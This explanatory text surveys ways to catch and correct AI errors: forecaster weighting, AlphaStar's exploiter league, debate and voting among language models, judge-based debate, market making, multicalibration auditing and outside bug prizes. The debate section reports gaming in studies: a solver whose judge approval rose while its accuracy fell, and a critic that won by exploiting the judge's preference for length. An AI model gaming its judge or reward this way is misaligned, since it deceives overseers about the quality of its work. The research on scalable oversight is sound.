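The outcomes of forecast events provide a check that the system can't produce itself, but they can take a long time to arrive. Suppose a developer runs two wheat forecasters side by side and shifts weight between them by Bayes' rule after each harvest. If one has the advantage that Ann had over Bob, about 0.08 in log loss per forecast, it takes about 57 results on average for its weight to reach a hundred times the other's. With one harvest a year, that takes about 57 years. Forecasting many regions would speed this up, but only if their weather differs.

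### AlphaStar's league

Developers can also train opponents solely to find an AI's weaknesses. The best-known example is AlphaStar, which DeepMind built in 2019 for StarCraft II, a game in which players build armies and fight in real time. Unit types counter one another somewhat as in rock-paper-scissors. A program trained only by playing against itself can therefore learn paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, and forget how to beat rock.

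AlphaStar trained in a *league* with three kinds of player, which *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) describes:

- **Main agents** play current and past versions of themselves, mostly the ones that give them the most trouble.
- **Main exploiters** look for weaknesses in the main agents.
- **League exploiters** look for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

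DeepMind (2019) explained that an exploiter's job was to expose the main agent's flaws rather than to win as often as possible against everyone. An exploiter with only one trick would do badly in a tournament, but the main agent still has to learn to counter that trick. In terms of the market checklist, the exploiters detect errors and are rewarded for finding them when they win, and further training corrects the main agent.

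AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three StarCraft II races and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). As with the Generals.io agent, a high rank doesn't show that nobody could train an opponent to beat it. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters with specific goals were much better at spotting weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters, which suggests that the original league had missed some.

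In tests of other agents, training against varied opponents made an agent harder to exploit, but it could still be exploited. In an experiment described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers froze the best agents from several training methods, including a league, and trained a new opponent against each. League training improved robustness, but every agent still lost more than half its games to its new opponent. In *VGC-Bench* (2025), a test of competitive Pokémon play, opponents trained to exploit each of the four strongest agents won about 100% of their games. KataGo's failed defences against the ring attack fit the same pattern.

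A league can prepare an agent only for the kinds of play its members use. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that racing agents trained together learned to coordinate in ways that failed with unfamiliar partners. The researchers therefore trained their main agent against past versions of itself and 20 fixed opponents with different styles.

Selection can narrow the variety of opponents. Some poker programs train in a league that keeps only the strongest past versions, so they rarely meet a badly flawed player. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) added deliberately weak opponents and older copies of the agent, and let the agent see earlier hands. In a simplified form of poker, the agent won about twice as much per hand from weak players as a program trained only in the league. Hiding the earlier hands removed roughly half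 its winnings, so the variety seems to have helped mainly because the agent could recognize whom it was playing.

Developers now use similar methods for language models. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes training a model against a diverse population of attackers so that it doesn't learn to resist only one of them. Such attackers can search through far more possible attacks than people can, but if they all come from the same model, they may all look for the same kinds of attack.

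### Discussion or a vote?

Copies of a language model can criticize each other's answers, which gives them more information than a vote does. Researchers use "debate" for two arrangements. In one, the copies read each other's answers, revise their own and then vote. In the other, they argue before a separate judge.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested the first arrangement with five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72.1% for a single copy, 73.8% for the best form of discussion, and 76.9% for a simple majority vote without discussion. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Without the arithmetic test, the vote and the best discussion are about equal for Qwen, but the vote is still about two points ahead for Llama.

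Choi and colleagues also prove that, in a simple model of discussion, talking doesn't make the copies more accurate on average. Suppose a copy gives the right answer 60% of the time, as if it had already counted three votes for that answer and two against. It then hears from five other copies with the same belief. On average three of them give the right answer, so the count becomes six to four, which is still 60%. A particular discussion may raise or lower that percentage. Real models can do better if they recognize good arguments instead of just counting answers.

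Small models often don't benefit from discussing their answers with each other. In *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), teams of ten copies of a model were no more accurate after discussion than copies that revised their answers alone, and discussion used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text. In the worst case, at least one copy had given the right answer but the team's vote missed it on 32% of the questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that discussion was slightly better than voting on average, with many gains and losses cancelling out.

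### Arguing before a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the second kind of debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable systems defend opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. They hoped that false claims would be harder to defend than to attack, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

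People do seem to benefit from such debates. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic. They arranged for about half of these judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but it didn't improve when a single copy argued for one answer. Even after a debate, their accuracy was only 7.6 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing.

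Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although chance could explain the fall. Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges deliberate. In panels of copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The reverse was true in panels of different models.

A critic helps a judge only if the critic knows something the judge doesn't and the judge checks what the critic claims. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that both conditions held in three of five pairs of models tested on programming and logic problems. In those three pairs, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points when a critic was added. Debate didn't help in the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than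 the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique may provide most of the benefit.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and, in a separate role, to criticize the solutions. A weaker, frozen Gemini model voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

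Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell, much as in Zhou's self-play experiments. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. So debate closed about 45% of the gap. The critic also kept accuracy near its peak, which may be more valuable because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

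The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also restricts useful criticism. A trader who talks others into a mistake still loses money when events settle the bet, but a debater who persuades the judge of a falsehood keeps the reward. Making the judge commit to its own answer first can help, but only when the judge can solve the problem.

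### A market for arguments

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed a version of debate that works more like a price. It has a predictor, a trader and a human, and works like this for a yes-or-no question:

1. The predictor estimates the probability that the human will answer Yes at the end of the process.
2. The trader gives the argument that would move the human's opinion furthest from that estimate.
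3. The predictor revises its estimate, and the trader looks for another argument.
4. When the estimates stop changing, the process ends. After training, the developer keeps the predictor and discards the trader.

Suppose the question is whether a bridge design is safe, and the predictor puts the chance of a Yes at 70%. The trader can point out that the bolts will corrode, which would lower the human's confidence to 30%. The predictor therefore has a reason to allow for corrosion before anybody mentions it. Eventually, its estimate should already account for every argument that could change the human's mind, just as an efficient price reflects public news.

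Even if this works perfectly, the estimate is efficient only as a prediction of what the human will believe. If a false argument convinces the human and no reply would change their mind back, the process settles on the false answer. The trader must also optimize only for the reward from its next argument. Otherwise it could collect more reward by releasing information in small pieces.

Another objection, from a comment under Hubinger's proposal, is that market making may take many more steps than debate. Suppose a judge who can add only two numbers at a time has to add up a thousand numbers. In a debate, the judge can follow the disputed half of the list at each step, and reaches a single number after about ten steps. In market making, the judge may need about a thousand arguments. The trader could save time by citing the predictor's own totals for each half, but the judge would then be relying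 on answers nobody had checked, and two wrong answers could support each other.

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version of Hubinger's idea, in which the same language model played both predictor and trader. The researchers compared the model's final answers with its first ones. Qwen3 models gained 6 to 10 percentage points on average, depending on the test. The GPT and Llama models mostly gained less, and some got worse. This wasn't a full test of the idea, because the predictor gave its own opinion instead of predicting a human's. Some of the gain may also have come from thinking for longer. The researchers didn't test traders that were trying to deceive.

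### Auditors that look for biased groups

An auditor can look for patterns in a forecaster's errors without understanding how the forecaster works. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum introduced a method for this in 2018. A forecaster is *multicalibrated* if it is calibrated both overall and within every group on a list.

Suppose the wheat model gives each of 1,000 fields a 60% chance of an above-average harvest, and 600 of them have one. The forecasts look perfectly calibrated. An auditor then separates the 500 fields that had a wet spring from the 500 that had a dry one:

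| | Forecast | Above-average harvests | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet spring | 60% | 250 of 500 | 50% |
| Dry spring | 60% | 350 of 500 | 70% |

The auditor corrects the wet-spring forecasts first, checks again, then corrects the dry-spring ones. Moving a group's forecasts by their average error *g* lowers the group's Brier score by *g*². Each group contains half the fields, so each correction lowers the overall score by 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005, and the two corrections together lower it from 0.24 to 0.23.

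Groups can overlap. Some of the wet fields may also have sandy soil, so correcting one group can create an error in another, and the auditor has to go through the list again. The process still ends, because every correction lowers the Brier score and the score can't fall below zero. If the auditor corrects only groups with at least 5% of the fields and an average error of at least 5 points, each correction lowers the score by at least 0.05 × 0.05² = 0.000125. The score starts at 0.24, so the auditor can make at most 1,920 corrections.

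When the auditor finishes, no group on the list has a large average error in the data the auditor used. Defensive forecasting gives a similar guarantee for a list of betting rules, but an auditor can correct a model that someone else built.

The guarantee covers only groups that the auditor can describe. If the data don't record irrigation, the auditor can't discover that forecasts are too low for irrigated fields, but an agronomist who visits them might. A program that searches for groups automatically can also represent only certain patterns, and may overlook the same ones as the forecaster.

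The auditor also needs enough independent results. Five hundred fields in one region may all have had the same wet spring and the same plant disease. The correction to 50% could then be wrong in the next wet spring, when the disease may not return, so the auditor should wait for results from several wet springs.

### Rivals and paid outsiders

A developer can create a limited form of market entry inside one system. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe the Hayek machine, a 1999 design in which small programs bid for the right to act. It resembles the auction that Oesterheld and colleagues use, except that each winner pays the previous one and later sells control to the next. A program that improves the situation can sell control for more than it paid. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's general version adds new programs one at a time, each with some starting money. But the designer chose the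 collection these programs come from, so somebody with an idea outside it still can't enter.

Separately built systems and independent people can bring such ideas. In McPheeters (2026), *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, nine language models each had an hour to write a program that plays the original StarCraft. The best predictor of a model's score was how often it practised against the seven strongest existing programs. The practice may not have caused the higher scores, because better models may choose harder opponents, and Claude Fable 5.1 did fairly well while practising almost entirely against weaker programs. Even the top model, GPT-6 Astra, won only 7% of its games against the three best human-written programs, so the people who wrote those programs evidently knew things about the game that the models hadn't worked out in an hour.

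Rival models are less useful for catching errors when they learn from the same data, because they can all have the same gaps. Cohen and colleagues use separate samples as their standard for independence. Models from different companies don't meet that standard, since they often give the same wrong answers. A second company therefore adds less of a check than its separate ownership suggests, but it may still have different data, methods and reasons to look for errors.

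People outside the industry can supply knowledge that is missing from every model, if somebody offers them a prize for finding errors. The prize has to grow as errors become rarer. If a search of the wheat model costs $1,000, a prize of $5,000 is generous when half of all searches succeed. If only one search in ten succeeds, the developer has to offer more than $10,000 to keep people looking.

A prize also doesn't correct the forecasts by itself, since the developer still has to change the model. An auditor can automate this step. Outsiders submit groups for which they think the forecasts are biased, the auditor tests each group on new harvests, and any bias that persists is corrected. The agronomist could then submit irrigated fields as a group, if somebody records which fields are irrigated.

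The developer could go further and let outsiders bet on the harvest, with the AI's forecast as the opening price. Users would then see the current price instead of the AI's original answer, so a successful bet would correct what they see. This would restore all five functions where the outcome becomes known and enough people trade. The AI and its critics would be efficient together, but the AI alone could still make errors that the traders routinely predict.

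| Candidate | Detection | Reward | Correction | Selection | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proof checker** | Finds every invalid step in a formal proof | Developer pays for the search | Blocks invalid proofs immediately | Only valid proofs survive | Anyone can submit a proof, but only of a formal statement |
| **Program tests** | Find failures on the inputs tried | Passing earns a training reward | Another attempt or more training | Code that passes survives | New tests, if someone outside the system writes them |
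| **Resolved events** | Reveal errors after the outcome | None built in | Only if somebody updates the system | Better methods gain weight, often slowly | None |
| **Trained adversaries** | Find weaknesses that people may miss | Wins against the target | Further training, often too narrow | Training favours the most troublesome opponents | New opponents, usually from the same developer |
| **Debate** | Finds flaws that a critic can explain | Judge's approval, even for a false claim | Judge rejects the answer, and training follows | Favours persuasive arguments | Little if the debaters are copies |
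| **Market making** | Finds arguments that would change a person's mind | Size of the change | Predictor revises its estimate | Favours accurate predictions of the person's opinion | Any argument the trader can produce |
| **Multicalibration** | Finds bias in groups the auditor can describe | None built in | Automatic | None | New groups, if the developer accepts them |
| **Separate rivals and paid outsiders** | Find whatever they think to look for | Sales, prizes or winning bets | Up to the developer, unless bets set the published answer | Customers leave worse systems, and bad bettors lose money | Open to new people and ideas, though shared training data weakens rival models |
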